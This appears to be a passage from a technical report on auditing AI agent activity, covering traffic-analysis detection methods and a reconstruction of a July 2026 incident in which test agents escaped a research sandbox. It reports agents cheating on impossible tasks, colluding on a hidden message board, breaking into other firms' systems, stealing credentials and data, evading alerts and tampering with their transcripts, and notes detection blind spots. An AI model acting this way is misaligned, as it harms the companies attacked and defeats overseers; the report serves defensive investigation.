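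It might also be possible to discount text that the model could be expected to write. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this idea against attackers who hide a model's weights, the numbers that define the model, in its output. A verifier checks each token (a word or part of a word) and accepts only those that are likely enough given the model and a fixed random seed. If the verifier would accept any token in the set A_t at position t, the whole output can hide at most

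Σ log₂ |A_t|

bits, where |A_t| is the number of tokens in the set. With two acceptable tokens at each of 1,000 positions, that is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The paper expects real leaks to be much smaller than its bound.

This would help less with an agent that has followed malicious instructions in a document. If the agent copies a password into an upload while following those instructions, the model would be expected to write the password, and the verifier would accept it. To find out what a large upload contained, an auditor needs a copy of the file from the sandbox or the destination.

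## Inferring an agent's behaviour from encrypted traffic

Even when the traffic is encrypted and the transcript is missing, an auditor may still be able to work out roughly what an agent was doing. Searching the web, downloading a file and writing a long answer produce packets of different sizes at different times. Studying these patterns is called traffic analysis. Most researchers treat it as a threat to privacy, because eavesdroppers can use it too. In tests, it identified familiar agents and tasks fairly well but often missed malicious runs that resembled ordinary work.

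### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides what packets contain, but not how many there are, how large they are, which way they go or when. An observer can combine these facts with the addresses and server names in connection records. The agent loop produces a fairly regular pattern, with an upload to the model before each reply and tool call. One cycle might look like this:

| Time | Encrypted traffic | Likely cause |
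|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 400 KB out to the model's provider | The harness sends the transcript |
| 1.2 to 6.0 s | Several hundred small packets in from the provider | The model streams its reply |
| 6.1 s | A DNS lookup, then 90 KB in from a website | A tool fetches a page |
| 6.9 s | 490 KB out to the provider | The harness sends the transcript with the page added |

If an agent's second upload is 90 KB larger than its first, the agent probably read about 90 KB between the two. This estimate works only if the harness resends the whole transcript uncompressed.

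Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded a run of Claude Code in which traffic came in bursts near the start of each step. Fetching a page caused DNS lookups and a download from the website. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic went to and from the model's provider, because Claude Code leaves the search to the provider. A site in the search results would therefore be missing from the sandbox's traffic unless the agent opened it.

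### From packets to a prediction

To infer activity from packets, researchers cut a recording into segments, each covering one run or one step, and turn each segment into a list of numbers called features. They train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which features go with which activity. They then test it on segments not used in training.

The features can be quite simple. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) calculates 176 statistics for each recording, including packet sizes, idle periods and the lengths of bursts (unbroken series of packets in one direction). *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides each recording into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers.

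Splitting traffic into individual runs is easier in a laboratory than in an audit. Pouryousef and colleagues knew when each run started and ended, and they assume that an observer can separate runs correctly. An auditor may have to separate the traffic of several agents that share a connection.

The score also depends on how the researchers split their data. If they repeat each task many times and assign the runs to training and testing at random, the training data will contain near copies of the test runs. The score then measures how well the classifier recognizes familiar tasks. To estimate how it would perform in a new incident, they would have to test it on whole tasks, agents or software versions that were left out of the training data.

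### Identifying agents, models and topics

Zhang and colleagues' classifier, AgentPrint, identifies which agent a person is using. They tested it on 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have customized for tasks such as drawing diagrams or searching scientific papers. They prepared 150 prompts for each GPT and recorded the traffic between a browser and the service. AgentPrint scored 0.866 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong identifications and missed ones. When the recordings also included GPTs outside the list of 50, it scored 0.848.

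AgentPrint did best on GPTs that used unusual outside services and worst on those that mostly wrote text. Its scores also benefited from traffic to other websites, such as linked pages that the browser opened. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, its F1 score on the 50 GPTs fell to 0.824. The GPTs' tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings lacked most of the tool traffic that a sandbox operator could record. AgentPrint's scores therefore don't show how well it would work on traffic from a sandbox.

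Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether traffic also reveals the model and the kind of work. They sent each of 60 prompts to 10 models 100 times, which gave them 60,000 recordings. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each model equal weight. Random guessing would score 10%. The classifier also identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, such as a request for code or a logic puzzle, with 76.7% accuracy. It could still identify the model when the prompts were reworded, but less accurately.

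The researchers also recorded teams of two to five agents working together, and the classifier identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. It could still detect the task from one agent's traffic alone. But they ran the models on their own server, and every agent in the teams used the same small model. Traffic from a busy commercial service would probably vary more.

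Packet sizes can reveal some of the text. Many services stream a model's reply one token at a time. If each token travels in its own packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the sizes 6, 6, 3 and 2 correspond to a reply that starts "Sure, there is a". A program trained on typical replies can guess the words from a long enough sequence of sizes.

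According to Canale and Soulis, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of assistants' responses this way and inferred the topic of 53%. A later attack, Whisper Leak, inferred the topics of prompts to 28 models from the sizes and timing of the reply packets. Major providers have since begun to combine several tokens in one packet or pad packets to standard sizes. Zhang and colleagues consider these defences largely effective at preventing attackers from reconstructing text.

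These attacks would not help much in finding stolen data. They rely on the model's reply arriving in the sandbox in small pieces. An upload usually leaves as fast as the network allows, in packets of the maximum size, so an auditor can work out its total length from the packet sizes but not the lengths of its words.

### The ANT benchmark

ANT (Agent Network Traffic) is closer to an audit because Li and colleagues recorded traffic on the machines where the agents ran. The dataset contains 3,114 runs of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code). Claude Code ran with three different models, giving five combinations of agent and model. Each run had its own virtual network to keep its packets separate, and the researchers saved the agent's session log along with the packets.

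The 20 tasks came mostly from public benchmarks and covered five scenarios: programming and data analysis, general questions, scientific questions, operating applications, and misuse. In the misuse tasks, the agent wrote attack code, tried to escape a restricted Python environment, or broke into a deliberately vulnerable website. The researchers left out runs in which the model refused to write attack code.

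The dataset has labels at three levels. Each run is labelled as benign or malicious, and by which of the five scenarios it belongs to. For the third level, the researchers used the session logs to cut the runs into 40,049 segments, one for each step, and had a language model describe each step. They then sorted the 3,295 different descriptions into 47 groups, such as "search", "code creation" and "credential attempt". The groups are rather loose. Repeating the sorting from different random starting points gave an agreement score of only about 0.51, where 1 means identical groups, so some errors at this level may come from the labels.

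Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods. Five classify individual connections and combine the results for each run. The other eight come from research on identifying the websites a person visits through encrypted connections, and classify the whole run. The researchers hid the network addresses so that the methods couldn't recognize a task by its server. The test of the benign and malicious labels used 209 runs:

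| Method | What it classifies | Accuracy | Errors in 209 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "benign" | Nothing | 90.4% | 20 |
| AWF | Whole run | 90.4% | 20 |
| FlowLens | Connections | 92.3% | 16 |
| YaTC | Connections | 92.8% | 15 |
| NetMamba | Connections | 92.8% | 15 |
| TFusion | Connections | 93.3% | 14 |
| TrafficFormer | Connections | 93.3% | 14 |
| Var-CNN | Whole run | 94.3% | 12 |
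| NetCLR | Whole run | 95.2% | 10 |
| BAPM | Whole run | 95.7% | 9 |
| TMWF | Whole run | 96.2% | 8 |
| ARES | Whole run | 97.1% | 6 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Whole run | 97.6% | 5 |
| Tik-Tok | Whole run | 98.1% | 4 |

The accuracies look high because only 20 of the 209 runs were malicious. AWF caught three malicious runs and wrongly flagged three benign ones, so it was no more accurate than labelling every run benign. FlowLens never flagged a benign run but missed 16 of the 20 malicious ones. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

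Most of the missed runs looked like ordinary programming. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the website break-ins, which involve scanning and many unusual requests, but none of the runs in the other two misuse tasks. An agent writing attack code exchanges text with its model and runs programs, as it does when writing any other code. Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did relatively well on all three tasks, so the traffic must differ in some ways from that of ordinary programming. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences include repeated attempts to get around restrictions and changes of strategy between attempts. A method that examines one connection at a time would probably miss these patterns.

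Even the better scores are uncertain. Deep Fingerprinting caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 62% to 97%. The test runs also came from the same 20 tasks as the training runs. The 3,114 runs covered only 659 distinct problems, and the researchers split each task's runs at random, so many test runs probably had a near copy in the training data. They didn't test the methods on a new kind of misuse, a new agent or a later version of the same agent.

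The methods identified the scenario with 43.1% to 72.7% accuracy, compared with 34.4% for always guessing the most common one. The methods often confused scientific questions with general ones, since both involve searching, reading and writing an answer. When the researchers retrained the eight whole-run methods on only the traffic to and from the model, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. Without that traffic, it fell by 4.3 points. An operator who recorded only the model traffic could therefore learn something about the task.

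Identifying single steps was hardest. The eight whole-run methods assigned 35.5% to 46.2% of segments to the right group, while always guessing "search" would have scored about 25%. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the segments but at least 91% of each method's correct answers. Many of the steps an auditor most wants to find are rare. For example, the test data contained ten attempts to use credentials, five attempts at an exploit and three file downloads.

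### What a prediction is worth in an audit

Traffic analysis can help an auditor decide which runs to read first. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, only about 7% of the runs Deep Fingerprinting flagged would be malicious, given its error rates. That is still about 70 times the share in the whole log. Dismissing the runs it didn't flag would be risky, because it missed three of the 20 malicious runs in the test.

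This kind of ranking is most useful when some transcripts are missing. If an operator has transcripts for 900 of 1,000 runs, an auditor can label those 900 and train a classifier on them. The training data comes from the same agent, version and network as the other 100 runs. The auditor should first test the classifier on tasks it wasn't trained on. A vendor's classifier may have been trained on different agents, and its performance could fall after an update to the agent. For example, if Claude Code began to run web searches from the sandbox, the traffic of every search would change.

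Identifying individual steps is less practical because Li and colleagues used session logs to find where each step began. An auditor who has the session log can read the steps directly, and one without it must guess the boundaries, which would probably lower the scores. Traffic can still help check a log that someone may have altered. If the log has a ten-minute gap but the packets show repeated exchanges with the model during that time, the agent was probably working.

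Most of these methods need the time, direction and size of every packet, which many operators don't record. FlowLens needs only the packet count, byte count, duration and typical gap between packets for each connection. Flow records contain most of these, but the method caught just four of the 20 malicious runs. A record of packet sizes and times takes up far less space than a full capture, but it can still expose personal information. Zhang and colleagues estimated how well an eavesdropper could guess people's occupations from the agents they use. For 49 volunteers, the right occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

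Canale and Soulis compare traffic analysis with records from the computer itself. They point out that traffic analysis gives a probability, but doesn't identify the program or user behind a connection. It also can't detect a model that runs locally, or a laptop outside the company's network. The laptop problem doesn't apply to a sandbox if all its traffic passes through the operator's network. The operator may also be able to identify the run and the program from its records of addresses and processes.

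Canale and Soulis also describe a more basic limit, which they call the behavioural twin. One script might send requests to a language model and run commands, while another does the same with an ordinary web service. If the two behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour can't tell them apart. In a small test on one workstation, two simple rules flagged every such twin as an agent. Canale and Soulis accept that the timing and volume of real traffic might separate many agents from ordinary scripts, but these can't show whether someone authorized the work. A permitted security test of a website would probably produce much the same traffic as ANT's website break-ins.

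Traffic analysis also can't identify the data that left. None of ANT's 47 groups is specifically for uploads, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the methods recognize uploads. Even a perfect upload classifier would label `customers.csv` the same way as a 2 MB file of test results sent to the same site.

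## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Several parties kept records of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and later published findings from them. OpenAI had logs of the systems its agents left, and Hugging Face had logs of the systems they entered. An intermediate machine that belonged to neither company held a log of many of the agents' commands. METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, sent people to read the agents' transcripts. The accounts agree on the main events but differ by hours on when the agents took over the intermediate machine.

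### The sequence of events

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent research model that OpenAI used only internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of the METR and Redwood review, states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some agents had impossible tasks because the vulnerability they had to use couldn't be exploited. These agents were usually the ones that started looking for a way to cheat.

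The agents got out through the package mirror, which ran Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are in UTC), they used a flaw in the mirror to reach a public website. On July 9 they took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and made it their base. According to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The same day, agents found a leaked login for a public storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and began using the account as a staging location.

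On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had set up on the mirror. Early the next morning, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose some of its secrets. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day. OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on one server to having administrative access to several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. They spent July 12 and 13 collecting more credentials and copying private data and source code, until Hugging Face cut off their network access.

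### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face's own logs covered only events on its platform. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's sandbox. These contained shell commands and the answers that agents submitted to the test. According to the company, as quoted by Schneier, its investigators then matched the commands with three sets of platform logs, from the servers that process datasets, the API, and the containers that run its software.

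The two kinds of log are more useful together. The sandbox log shows what an agent tried to do, and the platform log can show whether Hugging Face's servers did it. An entry in the platform log might also look like a normal dataset request to an investigator without the command that produced it.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an online replay of the incident, puts the total at 17,613 actions, which investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of the findings, gives the number for each day:

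| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21% | Setting up the base and a way to send commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 6% | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 44% | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials, reaching the source code |
| July 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

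Records from OpenAI's side support the daily pattern in this table. Wijk and colleagues found that messages on the agents' board also peaked on July 11, and that many agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons they couldn't determine. Those early endings may be why Hugging Face recovered only about half as many actions from that day.

The count is a poor measure of how much damage the agents did. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. An employee who worked on the investigation added that every destructive request to a cloud service used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. An auditor who counted deletion requests without checking for that setting would report deletions that never happened.

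The total also leaves out the start of the campaign. The first recovered action came more than 26 hours after the agents reached the internet, because the recovered logs come from a sandbox the agents took over later. Hugging Face retrieved only some of that sandbox's logs, so the true number of actions was probably higher.

Encryption hid much of the stolen data in the logs. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. They found the rest after working out the agents' key and decoding the traffic with a language model. The final count is a minimum because Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted data.

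An outside security company, HiddenLayer, had a third set of records. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which HiddenLayer wrote, describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents left files for one another. HiddenLayer's monitoring system listed 544 objects in these repositories and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools, command output, and stolen files. The uploads ran from 17:01 on July 11 to 01:38 on July 12. That is about 8% of the time covered by Hugging Face's reconstruction, but it includes the hours when the agents were gaining access fastest. HiddenLayer collected the files itself, so investigators can use them to check Hugging Face's account without relying on Hugging Face's logs.

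### OpenAI's timeline and the shared credential

OpenAI's timeline covers a much longer period, from April 20 to July 20. It draws on requests to the mirror, requests through the web cache and messages the agents wrote to one another. Three entries from the days after OpenAI rebuilt the mirror show how differently an auditor has to read similar records.

The first, at 12:56 on July 6, records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the mirror, all of which returned the status code 400 ("bad request"). It proves that something in the research environment was trying to get out less than 12 hours after the rebuild. The 400s probably came from the mirror itself, since OpenAI had just restricted the kinds of request that agents could make to it, and in that case no data left. The attempts probably came from agents doing other work, because the cybersecurity tests didn't resume until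 July 7.

At 00:06 on July 8, an agent reached issues.chromium.org, the public bug tracker of a web browser project. This shows that the rebuilt mirror could still act as a relay, but not that any private data went out, because viewing a bug report normally sends little more than the page's address. Any request to the mirror after that time might also have continued to the internet.

The third entry, at 16:01 on the same day, is a successful write with the code 201 ("created"). It was an MKCOL request, which creates a directory. Agents were using directory names as messages, so the name in the request was the message, and an ordinary request log could preserve its full text without storing any file contents. But the write went to an internal server, so it isn't evidence that data left. It also doesn't prove that another agent read the message.

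None of the three entries, as published, identifies the agent. Before the rebuild, the main obstacle to identifying it was that many sandboxes shared an Artifactory credential. The credential was meant for installing packages, but it also let agents store files on the mirror. In May, they used it to leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw.

On June 26, agents found a flaw that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator access. They then created two administrator accounts, nine minutes apart. No legitimate user had a reason to log in with these accounts, so every request from them was suspicious. That made them easier to investigate than the shared credential, although several agents could still have used the same account.

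OpenAI removed the shared credential from new sandboxes when it rebuilt the mirror. This closed the route to administrator access that the agents had used in June, but the agents could still write messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, the minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it create directories. Investigators therefore needed a transcript or another record from the sandbox to identify who wrote a message.

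### Two times for the first root command

The two companies give different times for when agents first had root access, meaning full control, in the Modal customer's sandbox. The relevant events all fall on July 9:

| Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:28 | Hugging Face | First recovered action |
| 03:32 | OpenAI | An access key and instructions for breaking into the sandbox appear on the message board |
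| 04:01 | Hugging Face, according to noze | Commands run as root in the sandbox |
| 08:30 | OpenAI | First code execution in the sandbox |
| 11:34 | OpenAI | First confirmed root access |
| 20:16 | OpenAI | Two agents have interactive root sessions |

Hugging Face's time for root access is 7 hours and 33 minutes earlier than OpenAI's, and four and a half hours earlier than the first code execution there in OpenAI's timeline. A time zone mistake is unlikely, because both timelines use UTC and time zones don't normally differ by 7 hours and 33 minutes. A clock that was wrong by hours should also have caused trouble when Hugging Face matched the sandbox's commands with its own logs. The times for later events agree much more closely. For example, noze dates the theft of a credential that gave access to several server clusters to 22:43 on July 11, and OpenAI places what appears to be the same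 event shortly before midnight.

The most likely explanation is that the companies had different records. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself. OpenAI had to find the first root command in its own records, among the activity of many agents, and its entry gives the first root access it could confirm. OpenAI's entry for 03:32 also suggests that root access came before 08:30, because an agent that could post full instructions had probably tried them.

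An auditor combining the two accounts should therefore write that agents had root access no later than 04:01. An investigator who searched the logs only from 11:34 onward would miss more than seven hours in which the agents could have used the sandbox to send data elsewhere.

### The three alerts

OpenAI's security tools raised three alerts linked to the agents' activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on the earlier signs. The first two alerts came before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so they couldn't have revealed that intrusion, but they could have led OpenAI to discover that its agents were working together and using the mirror to get around their restrictions.

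The first alert was for the June 27 network scan, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and allowed to continue. They had seen that agents were using the mirror as a message board and to reach other systems. The alert was easy to explain because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, but this test didn't call for agents to scan OpenAI's own network or talk to one another.

The second alert came on July 5, after the agents had used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. This time the responders found an unauthorized administrator account and plugins that could run commands, and they recognized that someone had taken over the server. They rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the following night the agents were using another flaw to reach the internet.

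The repair to the server didn't address the agents' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at the time or understand its significance. But the responders on June 27 had seen it, and another team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access around May 26. The people deciding whether to restart the tests therefore lacked some of the relevant facts that others at the company had.

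A search of the web cache's logs after July 5 might have changed that decision. On May 26, agents on an unrelated task had found leaked Hugging Face credentials and used them to write to a repository, request a new one, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. Their requests went through the web cache, and OpenAI later recovered entries for them. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but the activity would have shown responders that agents could already write to an outside platform with other people's credentials.

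Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to noze, several of its security tools detected something during the intrusion, but nobody connected the signals quickly enough or took them seriously enough.

OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 on July 19, almost six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face. It flagged unusual requests from the mirror's accounts to services that manage identities and permissions. The agents making these requests were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a different model had joined them that day, reusing signing-key material left by earlier agents. The alert therefore exposed the intrusion at Hugging Face only indirectly. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between the alert and then, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's systems for storing passwords and keys.

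### How the two investigations met

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before either knew they were investigating the same agents. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected. In the disclosure, Hugging Face had left open whether the attacker used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone can download.

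After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's investigators found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1. The file led them to the account that agents had used for staging. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes this match as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI's later technical report more cautiously says that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating one incident, and that the connection became stronger because Hugging Face had also found the mirror's hostname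 and the same Organization 1 account.

The hostname is the strongest of the three indicators, because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. The other two are weaker. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public places, where any other attacker could also have found them, and the login for the Organization 1 account had leaked too. Still, finding all three in one investigation makes a coincidence very unlikely.

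A match of this kind connects two investigations, but the companies still had to compare times, commands and transcripts to identify who performed each action. The match also depended on OpenAI copying the staging account's files before removing them from public view. If OpenAI had only deleted the files, it might not have found the credentials that prompted the call.

### What the agents took

OpenAI confirmed the loss of two files from a cybersecurity benchmark, along with source code, credentials and other private data:

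| Data | Where it went |
|---|---|
| A 16 MB private archive from CyberGym, a related benchmark | A public Hugging Face dataset, encrypted and in five parts |
| A 731 MB private CyberGym file | The Modal customer's sandbox, then OpenAI's research environment |
| Four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code | Out through the company's VPN, with a bundle of the code going to its own cloud storage |
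| Credentials for databases, the internal messaging platform and dozens of outside services | The agents' message board and staging locations, among other places |
| A small number of rows from private datasets | In one case, a public Hugging Face dataset |

The 16 MB archive would have been hard to find by searching the logs for unfamiliar destinations, because the agents uploaded it to Hugging Face itself, a site the company's servers contacted all the time. The agents used the company's public datasets both to send commands to those servers and to collect the results. They also split the archive into five parts, so no single upload was as large as the original file.

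Agents copied the larger file out twice. An agent first downloaded it to the Modal customer's sandbox, and a few hours later, at 17:28 on July 12, an agent fetched it into OpenAI's environment, using the mirror as a relay. Adding the two transfers gives 1,462 MB, but the agents took only 731 MB of distinct data. Both transfers matter because each created a copy that someone had to find and delete.

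Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test problems and solutions. OpenAI lists files and rows instead of whole datasets, so the two lists can't be compared item by item.

Hugging Face also concluded from network flow logs that nobody had extracted its internal dataset database in bulk, according to noze. Flow logs can support this conclusion because copying a large database generates a lot of traffic, even if it's encrypted. But the logs can't rule out smaller reads, and the agents did obtain some results from that database. Dubach likewise points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding of no bulk extraction doesn't mean that no data left.

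According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes in its repositories, but OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository on July 13 and proposed a change, which triggered an automatic process that contacted an outside address. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch (the separate copy that contained the change) without adding it to the main code. Both reports can be true if the review covered only what remained afterwards. An auditor should therefore check the logs of the automatic process as well as the current code, because that process can send data out even if nobody accepts the change.

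Deleting the public datasets couldn't recover copies that others had already made. HiddenLayer had copied most of the files in two of the datasets, and any other visitor could have done the same while they were online. The access logs for those datasets would be the best evidence of how many copies exist.

### Tying messages to agents

OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood reviewers two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files copied from the agents' main board, and about 1,300 transcripts. The reviewers estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, though other accounts describe this number differently. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the material on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

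The messages contained names that agents had chosen for themselves, often based on their tasks. In one, an agent calling itself V8REG_OS1608 asks V8BIGINT392B for details of its research. The names are enough to follow a conversation, but an agent could write under another's name. A transcript is stronger evidence of who wrote a message because it contains the command that created the directory. If the text in the command matches a message on the board, investigators can attribute the message to that run, unless the agent altered its transcript, as some tried to do.

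The reviewers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Two agents with the same task used it. The first, PHASEONE10841, started the board. The second arrived about ten hours later and went on to direct hundreds of others. An investigator who mistook them for one agent would have attributed both roles to it.

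The reviewers traced some of these instructions from agent to agent. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with the second PHASEONE agent, either directly or through other agents. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The sample still shows that the agent's influence went well beyond the messages it wrote itself, which counting messages per agent would not reveal.

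The message times are less certain than those in an ordinary request log because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them, and they warn of small errors. Such errors hardly affect a chart of messages per hour, but they could reverse the order of a question and an answer written seconds apart. An investigator who needs the exact order can look for a message that quotes or answers another and so must have come later.

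OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 on July 8, but the reviewers say the main board started that evening. The times probably differ because OpenAI's entry refers to a less important board, which the reviewers say agents set up about five hours before the main one.

The reviewers acknowledge that their data is missing a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. Agents also used other boards, and the analysis includes only agents that took part in the main board at some point, so it would omit any agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever writing on the main board. The data originally had larger gaps. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts in mid-August, after the reviewers had pointed out in their second draft what was missing.

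An auditor who has both messages and transcripts can measure such gaps. Suppose the auditor picks 200 messages at random from the transcripts and finds 180 of them in the copy of the board. The copy then contains about 90% of the messages these agents wrote, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The auditor can also pick messages at random from the board and look for them in the transcripts, which measures the share of messages whose authors' transcripts are missing. Neither test can detect a message absent from both sources, so an auditor would also compare both with the mirror's request log, which should have an entry for every directory an agent created.

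## Using language models to read the logs

Investigators of the July intrusion had far more material than they could read themselves. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recovered events, and many of the METR and Redwood reviewers' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Both teams used language models for most of the reading. A model can decode a payload, explain an unfamiliar command and read several log formats without a separate program for each. It can also miss events or report ones that never happened, so investigators have to check its output against the logs.

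### From a log to a timeline

The work usually has six steps, and ordinary programs do some of them better than a model.

| Step | Who does it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Split the log into pieces | A program | Separating two related events |
| Extract the events in each piece | The model | Missing an event or inventing one |
| Group the events by run | A program if the entries have identifiers, otherwise the model | Treating two agents with similar names as one |
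| Link the events to known indicators | A program | Missing an encoded indicator |
| Draft a timeline | A program sorts the corrected times, and the model describes the events | Describing an attempt as a success |
| Check the timeline against the raw entries | A program, then a person | Accepting a real entry that doesn't support the claim |

The log has to be split because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. At about 100 tokens per line, the earlier example log of 2,000,000 requests would be 200 million tokens, or 2,000 pieces of 100,000 tokens each. To reduce the cost, auditors can run the searches for known indicators first and give the model only the runs they flag. Each piece should keep one run's entries together and overlap slightly with the next, because an agent may read a file at the end of one piece and upload it at the start of another.

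The model should return each event in fixed fields, with the number of the log entry and an exact quotation from it. For the invented upload of `customers.csv`, the result might be:

```
entry=500  time=14:03:10.410  action=upload  sent=2000412  status=201
quote="uploads.codehost.example/kestrel/notes/files?name=customers.csv"
```

A program can then check that entry 500 exists and contains the quoted text. The entry records an upload, but that isn't enough to establish whether it was theft.

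### Hugging Face and the refusal problem

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from a model that sorts security alerts, then used analysis agents to go through the full log of the attackers' actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours rather than the days such work usually takes, but its disclosure gives no error rate for the agents.

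Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by other companies. Its requests included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching an outside company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

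The METR and Redwood reviewers had a similar problem at first with OpenAI's filters for hacking content. OpenAI then gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and Wijk and colleagues describe that access as crucial to their work. Most investigators can't count on a provider to make that exception during an emergency.

A model that refuses only some pieces of the log may cause more trouble than one that refuses them all. The refused pieces are probably the ones with the most attack code, so the timeline would have gaps around the most important events. The program that sends the pieces should record every refusal and empty reply, and the investigator should read the affected pieces or give them to another model.

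### Errors in the METR and Redwood review

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits for free and raised the reviewers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages. The reviewers checked what they could but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest.

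Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes in data analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating. During the intrusion, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second agent was the same kind of model as the first, so its review wasn't an independent check.

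GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The reviewers didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have.

Searches by the analysis agents also missed evidence. In an early test, the reviewers tried to trace 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and succeeded with three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. An early search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own transcripts. A later search for tampering found it in 96 transcripts but still missed a case the reviewers knew about. Another search, for agents that had considered warning a human, returned ten examples, but only three to six were real.

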